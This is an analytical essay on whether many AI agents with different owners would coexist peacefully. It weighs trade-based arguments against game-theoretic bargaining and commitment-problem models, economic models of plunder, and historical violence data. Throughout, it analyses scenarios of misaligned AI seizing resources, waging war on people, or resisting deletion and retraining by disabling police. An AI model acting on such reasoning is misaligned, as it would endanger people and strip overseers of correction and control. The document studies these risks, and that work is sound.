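# Would a society of many AI systems with different owners stay peaceful? The argument from trade and the record of history

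## The question and the argument that trade keeps the peace

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other systems. It might book a flight, run a server or negotiate a price. Its owner is the person, firm or state that it acts for and that has the legal right to direct it. Agents with different owners already deal with one another. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing such agents, describes agents from different organisations and jurisdictions that find each other, negotiate and build joint services without a central coordinator. The question is whether such agents would stay at peace if they became far more capable than people and came to run most of the economy.

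Some writers argue that such a society would mostly stay peaceful. In its simplest form, their argument is that many AI systems with many owners will all depend on one economy, and that no system will be able to defeat the others combined. Economists and historians call this last condition a balance of power. Under these conditions, each system will get more of whatever it wants by working and trading than by violence, so it will work and trade even if it isn't kind.

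The usual illustration is an AI whose only goal is to get more paperclips. It is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers or owners intended. Writers on AI risk have long used it to explain instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something because it helps achieve one's other goals, whatever they are. Factories, money and weapons all help with making paperclips, so the machine has an instrumental incentive to seize them. Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, uses the same example to argue that the incentive can favour peaceful work, since a paperclip maximiser could also take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seizing the world's factories would bring it ten billion paperclips, but that the attempt fails half the time and somebody then switches the machine off. The attempt yields five billion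 paperclips on average, so the machine does better by working if honest work brings in six billion.

If the odds of success are 90% instead of 50%, however, the machine goes to war. It also gains from any crime it can commit undetected, since it can add the proceeds of fraud to its honest wages. Some goals can't be bargained over at all, and Assadi concedes that there is probably no negotiating with an AI that has a serial killer's objectives. Instrumental incentives therefore favour peace only where seizure usually fails and cheating is usually discovered.

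### From Hanson to Assadi

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would like the future to hold. Most wanted weak robots that were stupid and easy to kill. The experts he had just met at a workshop were readier to accept capable robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main thing, and that robots who obey the law would be better neighbours than robots who share our values. He compared the question to choosing a new country if you had to leave your own. You would want a place where your skills earned good pay, goods were cheap, and the law kept thieves and murderers in check. You would not choose a country because its people were sickly and stupid, or because of how they answered a survey of values.

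That comparison fits a period in which robots and people are roughly matched. For the later period, when robots are vastly more capable and people have few skills left to sell, Hanson compared people to someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree can live well among people who have no use for his labour, so long as they respect his savings. Hanson added the condition that the same law must settle the robots' quarrels with one another and their quarrels with people. If it did, he thought, even a small share of a very rich world would pay for a comfortable human life near its margins.

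Hanson defended the position in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected disaster from a powerful AI with the wrong values. Hanson listed the reasons people have for fearing foreigners: an inherited dread of strangers, the prospect that richer newcomers will outbid them for scarce things such as sea views, and war and theft. He thought Chalmers's reasons for fearing robots were all on that list. He argued that trade, contract, law and treaties already keep the peace among people who look and act differently, and that these depend far more on making commitments and monitoring key acts than on sympathy. The same post makes a less comforting comparison with the time when cars replaced horses. People who loved working with horses lost income, but the horses did far worse, because most could not earn their keep. Hanson answered that people, unlike horses,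 can save, and that modest savings now could support many descendants if property rights are secure in the future.

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, grants for the sake of argument that some AI, or some alliance of AIs, could take over the world. He asks whether it would gain more by going to war than by getting rich within a system of compromise, trade and law. War uses up resources that could have produced something, and the attacker may lose. Even planning a war is dangerous, because each additional ally makes exposure more likely. Barnett argues that weak humans would be easy to beat but would also pose little threat, so beating them would bring little. He doubts that a single AI would get the chance to take over. Wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among firms are all very unequal, but a single party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. AI systems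 become obsolete too, so each generation has a reason not to make a custom of robbing the old and weak.

In one outline of the argument, Barnett gave a catastrophic AI takeover within fifty years a chance of maybe 10%. His point about weakness has a gap, because even if nobody fears a harmless party, others may still attack it to take something valuable it has, such as land.

Assadi's version goes furthest, because it does not require people to do useful work. In the law-review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) base their hopes on trade in which each side has something to offer the other. On the podcast AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi explained that his proposal does not assume that AIs want to hire anybody. People could be pure rentiers, living entirely on income from property. He thinks they would still be safe, because AIs with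 property of their own would fear losing it once any group's property could be taken.

This version requires AI systems to own property, which they currently do not. An AI agent's earnings belong to its owner, so the owner would bear the loss if the property system collapsed. The owner's caution restrains the agent only as far as the agent does what the owner wants. A misaligned agent with no property has nothing comparable to lose, which is why Assadi, like Salib and Goldstein, wants the law to give it a stake.

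Opponents argue that bargains last only between parties of comparable strength, and that people would not match AIs for long. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), liken advanced AI to an invasive species because developers design it to do what people do, and so to occupy the same niche. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), expect that people would soon have little to offer AIs that think hundreds of times faster, and note that humans helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, that AIs could keep property rules among themselves that exclude people.

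### Two meanings of stability

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "stable", which can mean that AI systems don't fight one another or that people among them keep their lives and the property they live on. Either can exist without the other. In the late nineteenth century the European powers divided most of Africa among themselves with little fighting between them, but this peace did not protect Africans. Conversely, AI systems could raid each other's data centres for years while people stayed safe and continued to receive their pensions.

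An exchange on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 shows how easily the two are confused. Tamay Besiroglu, a colleague of Barnett's, argued that even if AIs had much to gain from dominating people, war would be an inefficient way to do it, so one should expect a negotiated settlement that benefits both sides. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what the benefit was being compared with. He gave the example of Qing China, which also reached a settlement with Britain in the Opium Wars. Settling may have been better for China than fighting on, but it was not better than never having met the British Empire. Besiroglu replied that a peaceful change was much less of a worry, and that people might share in a far larger economy. Neither man was forecasting a shooting war at this point, but they disagreed about how much people could lose without one.

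They could lose a lot without a war, through expropriation or displacement. Expropriation means taking a group's property without its consent or fair payment, which a government can do by passing a law. Displacement means that one group loses land, resources or numbers to another. This can happen through violence, but also through competition, as when horses lost their place in the economy.

### Five conditions

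The argument from trade leans on five conditions, and one can read any historical case by asking which of them held:

1. Each side needs what the other produces.
2. Taking by force is costly.
3. Both sides stand under one enforced law.
4. The strong cannot easily combine.
5. No obvious line marks one group off as a target.

People and AI systems clearly need each other today. *Against Coercion* (2026), which argues for a social contract with AI systems, points to the power grids, supply chains and legal institutions that people maintain and digital minds could not do without. Need can also restrain a party with overwhelming power. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which people could eradicate but instead protect because they understand pollination.

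Even if AI systems do every job better than people, both sides can still gain from trade because of what economists call comparative advantage, which means being better at one task relative to one's other tasks. In *AI rights for human safety*, a forum discussion of the Salib and Goldstein article, one of the two imagines an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and which is short of computer chips. It could maintain its own servers better than any human, but it would have to use chips to steer repair robots instead of finding primes. It may therefore prefer to have people do the maintenance in exchange for something it can provide with almost no resources, perhaps a vaccine. He does not guarantee this outcome, and writes that "we may be doomed" if the most efficient way to get more of the scarce resource were to cover the Earth in solar panels.

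A commenter there raised a seemingly harder problem. Trade theory assumes that the number of workers is roughly fixed or grows slowly, but a factory can turn out new AI workers like any other goods, including cheap ones that specialise in server maintenance. Comparative advantage ensures that people will have something to sell, but not that they will earn enough from it to feed themselves.

How much an attacker loses by using force depends on whether the victims can resist, whether the fighting destroys what the attacker wants, and whether anyone punishes the attacker. Ege Erdil, who appeared on the podcast with Besiroglu, observed that the United States could easily invade Guatemala but has no reason to. He thought AIs that already received almost all the income in the economy would gain little by seizing the rest, and would damage the rules under which they had grown rich. That is plausible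 for an AI whose goals can be met within the present economy. But for an AI that could build power stations across the solar system, a war on Earth that set it back fifty years and damaged those rules might be a small loss.

The argument needs a shared property system, meaning one set of ownership rules enforced for all the groups concerned. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh stress in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that voluntary trade depends on property, contract and agency law, institutions that people built for people. In ancient Athens a man had to be on the register of his father's village unit before he could own land or go to court over a contract. Hadfield and Koh suggest that something similar might work for AI agents, with each agent that makes contracts registered to an identified human or firm that is responsible for everything it does. The open internet has no such register,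 and according to *AgentCity* no single party there has the authority or the ability to impose rules on everyone's agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) does not count an open network of agents as a society, however often they interact, because they share no norms and no way of settling disputes. Hanson and Assadi need a shared property system more than anyone else, because the people in their scenarios have nothing to sell.

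Whether the strong can combine depends first on takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. After a fast takeoff one system might stand alone, and there would be no society of many AIs. Assadi accepts that his argument fails in that case, and puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5–10%. After a slow takeoff there would be many systems, but they might still act as a bloc. Patel pointed out that AIs are often copies of one another and can deal with each other more easily than with people. Barnett expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, so that people would see power concentrating and could respond. Assadi adds that even perfectly rational parties miss good deals, both because they conceal their strength from one another and because of commitment problems, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able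 to break it and will want to.

These are decent reasons to doubt that AIs will come to act as a single agent, but weaker reasons to doubt that they could agree on one subject, such as who owns the land that people now hold.

An obvious line between two groups is dangerous because potential allies can easily see whom to combine against. Hanson advised having people and robots live intermingled, so that natural alliances would include some of both, and minimising the ways in which institutions formally treat them differently. Erdil doubted that "all AI" is a natural class, and asked why the young don't band together against everybody else. Separate owners help, because the agents of two rival shipping firms have opposite interests however alike they are inside. But the difference between a person and a machine is very easy to see, and the law adds to it by letting only people own property.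 Assadi worries about this division, and cites slave revolts that ended in the indiscriminate killing of free people.

Some of the conditions do more for peace among AI systems than for the safety of people. The heavy losses from using force and the difficulty of forming a coalition would keep AI systems from attacking each other even if people had died out long before. They protect people only where attacking people in particular would bring heavy losses or split the attackers. Human safety therefore depends more on mutual need, a shared law and the absence of a dividing line, and mutual need is the most likely of these to fade as the machines improve.

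### What history can show

Erdil's examples of restraint were Guatemala and Sentinel Island, which the United States could conquer but leaves alone. Patel answered with Cortés and the East India Company, which could have kept trading with the Mughals but took over instead. All of these cases are real, so anyone free to choose among them can support either conclusion. Deciding beforehand which conditions to look for partly guards against this. Each case is then evidence about whether a mechanism such as need, law or the expected harm from fighting was present, whether it kept the peace, and what had changed when it stopped doing so.

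Used this way, history can refute sweeping claims. If one people traded profitably with a stronger neighbour for generations and then lost its land, trade does not always protect the weaker side. Similarly, a single weak group that stayed rich for centuries disproves the claim that the strong always take everything. But history can't show how likely each outcome is, because conquests fill chronicles while neighbours who never fought leave few records, which makes the known cases a biased sample.

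The parties were also all human, or close relatives. They needed the same food and land, caught one another's diseases and took nearly twenty years to raise a child to adulthood. An AI system can be copied a thousand times within hours, and it doesn't need farmland for food, though it could perhaps use the land for solar panels. Some of the differences favour people, though. People build and train the AI systems they may one day have to live among, whereas the Aztecs had no influence over how Cortés was raised.

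## When trading pays more than taking: the formal models

The argument from trade compares what an AI system could get by force with what it could get peacefully. Economists and political scientists modeled this comparison long before anyone applied it to AI, mostly to explain why states fight, why rulers tax instead of plundering, and how villagers dealt with bandits. In nearly all of these models violence is wasteful, so both sides could do better without it. The harder questions are whether they can reach a deal and keep it, and how much the side that would have lost a war gets from the deal.

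### The bargaining range

The bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, starts from the fact that wars destroy things. Suppose AI systems and people, each acting as a single side, both want a prize worth 100. The AI side would win a war with a probability of 70%, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 60 to the AI side (70% of 100, minus 10) and 20 to people (30% of 100, minus 10). That adds up to only 80, because the war destroys the other 20. Any split that gives the AI side between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both sides than fighting, and these splits are called the bargaining range.

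The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a version of the model in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. If the AI side wins with probability *p*, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to it and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to people. Both sides prefer a deal to war if the AI side's share is between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), a range of width *d*. So the room for a deal depends only on how destructive the war would be, while each side's share depends mostly on its chance of winning.

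Peace therefore doesn't guarantee anyone a decent share. If the AI side's chance of winning rises to 99% and the cost of war falls to 0.1 for each side, the AI side expects 98.9 from fighting and people expect 0.9, so every split in the range gives people between 0.9 and 1.1. The 0.9 minimum holds only if war costs people no more than it costs the machines. If it would cost them 1 or more, which seems likely in a war they are almost sure to lose, they have nothing to gain by fighting and would accept a share of zero. The most they could get would still be 1.1.

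Hanson's retirees might live well on 1% of a very rich world. But people get about 1% here because they would win one war in a hundred. If their chance of winning shrinks towards nothing, the most they can get shrinks to the AI side's losses from the war, which are 0.1. Much therefore depends on how people would lose. Bombing that wrecked power stations and data centres would do heavy damage to AI systems that run on them, whereas an engineered disease that killed people and left the machines alone might do those systems very little harm. Salib and Goldstein mention one grim way for people to increase the AI side's losses, a "dead hand" that would automatically destroy resources AIs value if they took over, though it could also destroy those resources by accident.

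### Disagreement about who would win

Even if peace is always better than war, one reason wars happen is that the two sides disagree about their odds of winning. With the same costs of 10 each and a prize of 100, an AI side that puts its chance at 70% will hold out for 60. If people think the AI side's chance is only 45%, they put their own at 55% and hold out for 45. The two demands add up to 105, which is more than the prize.

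With these losses from war, the estimates can differ by up to 20 percentage points before the range disappears. If each side would lose only 0.1 points, a difference of more than 0.2 points is enough to eliminate the range. Wars with small losses are therefore bad for people in two ways, because the stronger side will give up less and there is almost no room for error in the estimates.

Goldstein expects AI systems and people to make large errors in estimating their chances of winning a war against each other. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons, for example, may not harm AI systems. Both sides also have a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when each side's strength is hard to judge. He suspects that many people will keep thinking of AI systems as docile tools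 and so will put their own chance of victory at 100%, which would make bargaining nearly impossible.

He considers the objection that two sides can be equally uncertain without disagreeing, since both may settle on 50%. He answers that AIs and people may analyse the same data in very different ways. That is plausible for an alien intelligence, but perhaps less so for systems that learned most of what they know from human writing. Human overconfidence seems a more serious worry.

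### Promises that nobody can rely on

Some wars would happen even if both sides knew the odds exactly, because a commitment problem arises when one side is about to become much stronger (Robert Powell, *War as a Commitment Problem*, 2006).

Suppose the prize is now an income of 100 a year for eleven years. People have a 30% chance of winning a war against the AI side this year, but only a 5% chance from next year on. The winner keeps the income for the remaining years, and a war in any year costs each side 10. If people attack now, they have a 30% chance of 1,100, which is worth 320 after the cost of the war. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 this year. From next year the AI side could fight for the remaining 1,000 and expect 940, so it will never accept a deal that leaves people more than 60. Peace is therefore worth at most 160 to people, half of what they expect from attacking.

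Both sides would prefer a deal to war. A war now gives the AI side 760 and people 320, and it wastes 20. If people got 330 in all and the AI side got 770, each would be 10 better off. But at least 230 of the people's share would have to come in the later years, when the AI side would do better by fighting than by handing it over. Even if the AI side makes its promise sincerely today, people have no way to hold it to that promise later, so they attack.

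Peace fails here because the shift in power is large and sudden. If people's chance fell only to 21%, they could hope for as much as 220 in the later years, which is just enough to make peace as good as war. Peace could hold even with the full drop to 5% if it came in ten yearly steps of 2.5 points. People could then hope for up to 285 after this year, which, added to this year's 100, is better than attacking. Fearon made the general point in 1996, and Goldstein draws on it when he argues that AI is a bad case of this problem. He expects AI capabilities to keep growing as developers spend more on data and computing power, to jump sometimes without warning, and perhaps to grow faster once AI systems do the work of improving AI systems.

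Some deals make matters worse because they change the balance of power. AI systems become weaker if they agree to an off-switch, as people do if they agree to let AI systems improve themselves. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement still shifts some power to the AI systems, and the next round of bargaining starts from that new balance.

The same arithmetic applies when both sides are AI systems. An AI system whose rival is due for a big upgrade next month has the same reason to strike first. In a society of many AI systems, however, it would also have to consider how the others would respond, since some might be the rival's allies.

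### War between AI and people

Goldstein concludes that disagreement and shifting power together make war between AI systems and people fairly likely, even if both behave rationally. He adds that such a war might be hard to limit. In his example, each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best by matching the other's choice, so its decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

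Human enemies often coordinate on focal points, lines so obvious that each side expects the other to respect them. Examples include a shoreline and the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons. These lines usually work because each side can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein doubts that this would work in a conflict between humans and AI systems. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities, where people can't bomb them without killing other people.

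He therefore proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and making the two sides more alike. He suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a conflict could be about a border. He also suggests publishing a list in advance that pairs each human city with a cluster of computers that people would destroy if the city were destroyed, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard.

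An AI state in Antarctica would create the kind of dividing line that Hanson wanted to avoid. Goldstein also suggests ways to work against such a division, including building AI systems on many different designs, so that they find it harder to act together, and giving each one a strong attachment to an existing human state. These proposals seem more natural for AI systems with many different owners, since those systems start out mixed in with people.

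Goldstein's conclusions hold only for AI systems of roughly human strength. He thinks that if the AI side were overwhelmingly stronger, strategic models would no longer apply, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. His conclusions also require that AI systems can act together. He imagines them pooling money in cryptocurrencies and punishing defectors with cyberattacks, and he notes that they could fight something like a civil war without a government. He doesn't estimate how likely AI systems are to cooperate in these ways.

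### A way out through contracts

Salib and Goldstein ask how the law changes these incentives. Under present law an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner may delete, retrain or copy it at will. A company has good reason to delete or retrain a misaligned system, because a system that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less to it than a replacement that shares 80%. The misaligned system has reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals once the company switches it off. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the owner, so it has reason to disable them too.

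They turn this into a game with two players, and give it the following payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000; people 1,000 | AIs 5,000; people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0; people 5,000 | AIs 3,000; people 3,000 |

Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent. So both attack and get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two rational players who make each other worse off.

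Threatening AI systems with punishment doesn't help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing further to fear. Promising not to delete them helps only a little. In one version of the game, people still make the AIs work for them but treat them well enough that obedience is worth 1,500 to the AIs and 3,500 to people. The AIs then prefer obeying to a mutual war. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because people would have to give the AIs at least 1,000 to prevent a fight and would keep at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also have to believe that people will honour the promise even when they would gain by breaking it.

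Contracts work differently because they create new value. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, each party is tempted to take what it wants and give nothing, so neither agrees to trade. If a court can enforce the contract, both keep their word, and in the model each gains 3 from every exchange. A successful attack yields 5,000 but ends the game, whereas the players can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than 5,000, which makes peace the better choice.

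The parties can't get the same result by signing a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case. Small contracts are enforceable because breaking one leaves the court in place. For such contracts to work, AI systems also need the right to own property, or else anyone could take their earnings, and the right to sue people who damage them. Salib and Goldstein would withhold some other rights, including the rights to copy themselves freely, to improve themselves and to have broad privacy, because these could upset the balance of power or hide how strong the AIs have become.

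They acknowledge several limits. Even with contracts, mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside peace, because an AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. They hope that a clear law would lead both sides to expect peace. The model also covers only AI systems of moderate power, and it treats all people as one player and all AIs as another, though they think the first human-level AI might really act as one player if its copies shared the same goals.

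This simplification matters a good deal when there are many owners. A company that switches off a misaligned system gets the whole benefit, while any retaliation may fall on everybody. One reckless firm could therefore provoke a conflict that nearly everyone wanted to avoid. But AI systems that had grown rich from trade would have a reason to help stop an AI that attacked.

The figure of 1,667 also rests on generous assumptions. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value future gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before peace becomes the better choice. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. A 0.1% chance at each exchange that the relationship will end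 has the same effect. Their model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total however late it strikes, even though the other side has been getting richer and there is more to steal.

As evidence that trade leads to peace in practice, they cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other, which have less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings are encouraging, but they may depend on people coming to trust or like those they trade with, and the model is supposed to work for an AI without such feelings.

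### What comparative advantage leaves out

In the model, people always have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein defend this with comparative advantage. Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

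The example leaves out the resources Betty lives on. Alice can't turn Betty's house and food into more hours of legal work, but an AI that hires people might be able to turn the resources they live on into more hours of its own work.

Suppose a hectare of land feeds one person, whose work is worth 1 to an AI. If machines used the hectare instead, say for solar panels, it would yield 50. The AI gets nothing from the person if it ignores him and up to 1 if it hires him, so trade beats no trade, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts. But the AI gets 50 if it takes the land and lets him starve, so taking beats hiring unless it costs the AI at least 49. The theory only compares trade with no trade, and assumes that both parties exist and keep what they own. Economists who study the American frontier have asked whether settlers gained more by trading for land or by raiding for it.

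Salib and Goldstein concede the point for resources that people use up. If their prime-number AI were short of energy instead of chips, it would do the work itself, because keeping people alive takes energy. It would also have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply. So their result depends on whether people can do without the resource that is scarcest for AI systems.

The hectare example also shows why Hanson and Assadi put their hopes in property rather than jobs. If the person owns the land and the law protects him, he can rent it to the machines for up to 50. Growing food for one person still takes a hectare, so it also costs about 50, which he can just afford. Someone with no land who earns 1 can't afford food unless farming improves so much that a fiftieth of a hectare can feed him. The legal protection has to be strong, because an AI that pays 50 in rent for land that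 yields 50 gains nothing from the deal, and only the fear of punishment keeps it from taking the land.

Trade can also stop without any theft. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a fixed amount of money circulating among agents, which may be people, AI systems or countries. Each agent spends a fixed fraction of its money with every other agent and the rest on producing things for itself. The paper examines which spending habits would serve each agent best in the long run.

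With two agents, neither will buy from the other unless doing so at least doubles what it gets for its money. Suppose B spends everything it has with A. If A makes everything for itself, all the money ends up with A and stays there. If A instead spends everything with B, the money goes back and forth, and A holds only half of it on average. What A buys must therefore be at least twice as good as what it could make. If B never buys from A, A has even less reason to buy, because the money it spends with B never comes back and A ends up with nothing.

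With three or more agents, Cai and colleagues find equilibria in which weaker agents stop buying from much stronger ones. The strongest agents, including superintelligent ones, then contribute nothing to the weaker ones, and the two groups no longer need each other, even though neither has attacked the other.

The result depends on the fixed habits and on a fixed benefit for each dollar spent. In a real market, an AI company whose products nobody could afford would have a reason to cut its prices, and a large enough cut would make the products worth buying again. In the model, people who can still feed themselves from their own land also have little to fear. But if they need that land and can't defend it, the loss of trade removes one of the reasons for others to leave them alone.

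### Restraint without equality

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) accepts most of the pessimists' assumptions. His AI is far stronger than people, doesn't care about them at all and wants their resources (zinc, in his example). He weakens people's position step by step, asking each time whether the AI would take everything.

At first people can still punish theft, so the AI buys its zinc as long as people would be better off punishing a theft than tolerating it. If they wouldn't be, their threat to punish isn't credible. Thompson observes that people would probably tolerate some small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI that understood this could steal amounts too small to be worth punishing.

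Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. If the AI takes everything, people move to a rival that takes less, so it has a reason to take only part of what they have and leave enough for them to stay. This protects people only if they can leave, some rival treats them better, and the rivals don't collude. It protects people less when they live off their land, as miners do, because they can't take the land with them. Thompson also starts with rivals that can't rob one another, so he assumes peace among the AI systems instead of explaining it.

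In a harsher case there is nowhere to go. The AI could still hold back, because people who lose everything stop producing. Suppose that it can take 100 this year and then only 10 a year, or tax people 40 every year for ever. By taxing it gives up 60 now and gains 30 in each later year. In Thompson's formula it taxes if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *S* is the 100 it could grab now, *s* the 10 it could take each year afterwards, *T* the yearly tax of 40, and δ the value it puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain today. With these numbers δ must be at least two thirds. An AI that values next year's gains at 70% of this year's will tax, and one that values them at 60% will plunder. A government that is tempted to confiscate a rich minority's property faces much the same sum.

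Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and may last for a very long time. But Barnett expects AI systems to become obsolete quickly, which makes their patience less clear. A system whose owner will replace it next year has little reason to care about gains from trade after that, unless its successor will have the same goals. Thompson also warns that giving an AI short-sighted goals to keep it from seeking power could make it more prone to plunder.

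Even a patient AI would tax people 95 a year if that didn't hurt production. The condition would then be easier to meet, because δ would need to be only about 0.06. In the model, the AI takes no more than people can lose and still keep working. Thompson accepts that slavery fits the same logic, but argues that a patient slave-owner would at least feed and educate his slaves and give them medical care if that made them more productive.

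His last case, in which an AI gets only one chance to take anything, borrows from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. People produce just enough to live on, so there is nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, and people then work off the debt. It does this if it is patient enough to wait for delivery, and otherwise ignores them. This works only if people can refuse to work and the AI would rather ignore poor people than rob them, which may not be true if it wants the land they live on.

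Thompson concludes that plunder is complete only if punishment, escape and patience all fail. But all his cases of restraint also require people's output to be worth having. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, but in the hectare example a worker who produces 1 can't pay a tax of more than 1, while the AI would get 50 a year from his land once he was gone. In the formula, *s* is then larger than *T*, and no amount of patience makes it worth keeping him. A patient AI would be more willing to put resources into removing him, because it would value the many years of income afterwards.

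### Many rivals and no ruler

People in Thompson's model are safer with several AI systems than with one, so it matters whether several would remain. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied the general problem in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995). He defined anarchy as a situation in which rivals can seize and defend resources and no higher authority keeps order. Each rival divides its resources between production and fighting. Hirshleifer found that anarchy can last only if strength is not too decisive in fighting and each rival's income stays above what it needs to survive.

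A simple calculation shows why decisiveness matters so much. Suppose two rivals hold 55 and 45 units of land, and each spends the same fraction of its resources on arms, so their forces also stand at 55 to 45. If strength isn't very decisive, a stronger army wins only a little more land. Let the ratio of their holdings after each round of fighting be the square root of the ratio of their forces. The split then goes from 55–45 to about 53–47 and then 51–49, so the rivals drift back towards equality. If strength is very decisive, let the new ratio be the square of the old one. The split then goes to 60–40, 69–31, 83–17 and 96–4. The small lead becomes nearly total control in four rounds because each gain in land supports a bigger army.

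It is hard to tell which of these is closer to a conflict between AI systems. An AI that captures a data centre can run copies of itself there almost at once, so its gains would add to its strength much faster than a king's would. A surprise cyberattack might also disable a rival before it could respond. But a system with backups in twenty countries is hard to destroy, and other systems could join forces against a leader while it was still at 60. We can't use Hirshleifer's result to predict balance or collapse until we know how decisive such attacks would be.

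AI systems and people differ most in the survival condition. Rivals who put more resources into fighting have less left to live on, and the poorest drop out first. An AI system that runs short of electricity can shut down some of its copies and restart them later, but people can't go a year without food. A contest among AI systems could therefore remain in balance while using so much land and energy that people fell below the income they need to survive.

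## Medieval Iceland: peace among many armed chiefs without a state

In Hirshleifer's model, armed rivals can coexist without a ruler. Medieval Iceland is one of the best-documented societies of this kind, and it lasted more than three centuries. How impressive that is depends on how peaceful human societies usually are, with or without a state.

### How peaceful human societies are

The longest records of murder come from Europe. The criminologist Manuel Eisner found in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* that serious violence between individuals fell greatly there from the mid-sixteenth century to the early twentieth. HumanProgress, a website that collects evidence of improving living conditions, cites his estimates for earlier periods. England in the fifteenth century had about 24 killings a year for every 100,000 people, and fourteenth-century Florence had 150, the highest known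 rate. Western European countries now have about one. Over fifty years, a person had roughly a 1% chance of being killed at the English rate and about a 7% chance at the Florentine rate.

The early figures are uncertain. Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues, in *Hard numbers?*, object that the sources differ widely in kind, the data have large gaps, and nobody knows medieval populations with any precision. If a town had 5,000 inhabitants rather than 10,000, the same number of killings gives twice the rate. The graphs also look more exact than the data. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) uses a later set of Eisner's estimates, which cover ranges of years, and plots each at the midpoint of its range. Halving a population estimate can't turn a rate of 1 into a rate of 24, so some decline seems likely, but its timing and size are much less certain.

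The growth of states may help explain the long fall in violence, but it can't be the whole explanation. Some evidence from stateless peoples supports it. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the Kalahari Bushmen, before state authority reached them, killed one another at more than four times the American rate of 1990. But violence rose again across the West between about 1960 and 1990, when governments were hardly getting weaker. Eisner, in *Modernity Strikes Back?*, attributes both the long fall and the later rise mainly to fights between men in public, and suggests that changing ideals of how to live may explain them.

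States also break down. Fearon and David Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), counted about 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 that each killed at least a thousand people. That is roughly a 2% chance of a new war per country per year. If every country ran the same risk, about seven in eight would have a civil war within a century, but the wars cluster in poor countries. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempted coups, about half of which succeeded. An AI society "as stable as human society" could therefore resemble modern Norway or a country where the army seizes power every ten years.

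### Hobbes on equality

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, just after the English Civil War, and explained peace by the fear of a ruler strong enough to punish everyone. He started from the premise that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought this equality made life without a ruler worse, because people of similar ability want the same things and strike first out of fear. This vulnerability also gives the strongest man a reason to accept a ruler, since his own strength will never make him safe.

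Other explanations of peace rely less on rulers. Neighbours deal with each other for years, so a cheat loses future trade, and a victim's relatives may take revenge. These explanations also assume that people can hurt those who wrong them, if only by refusing to trade. In 1751 David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but we would owe them no justice and they could own no property.

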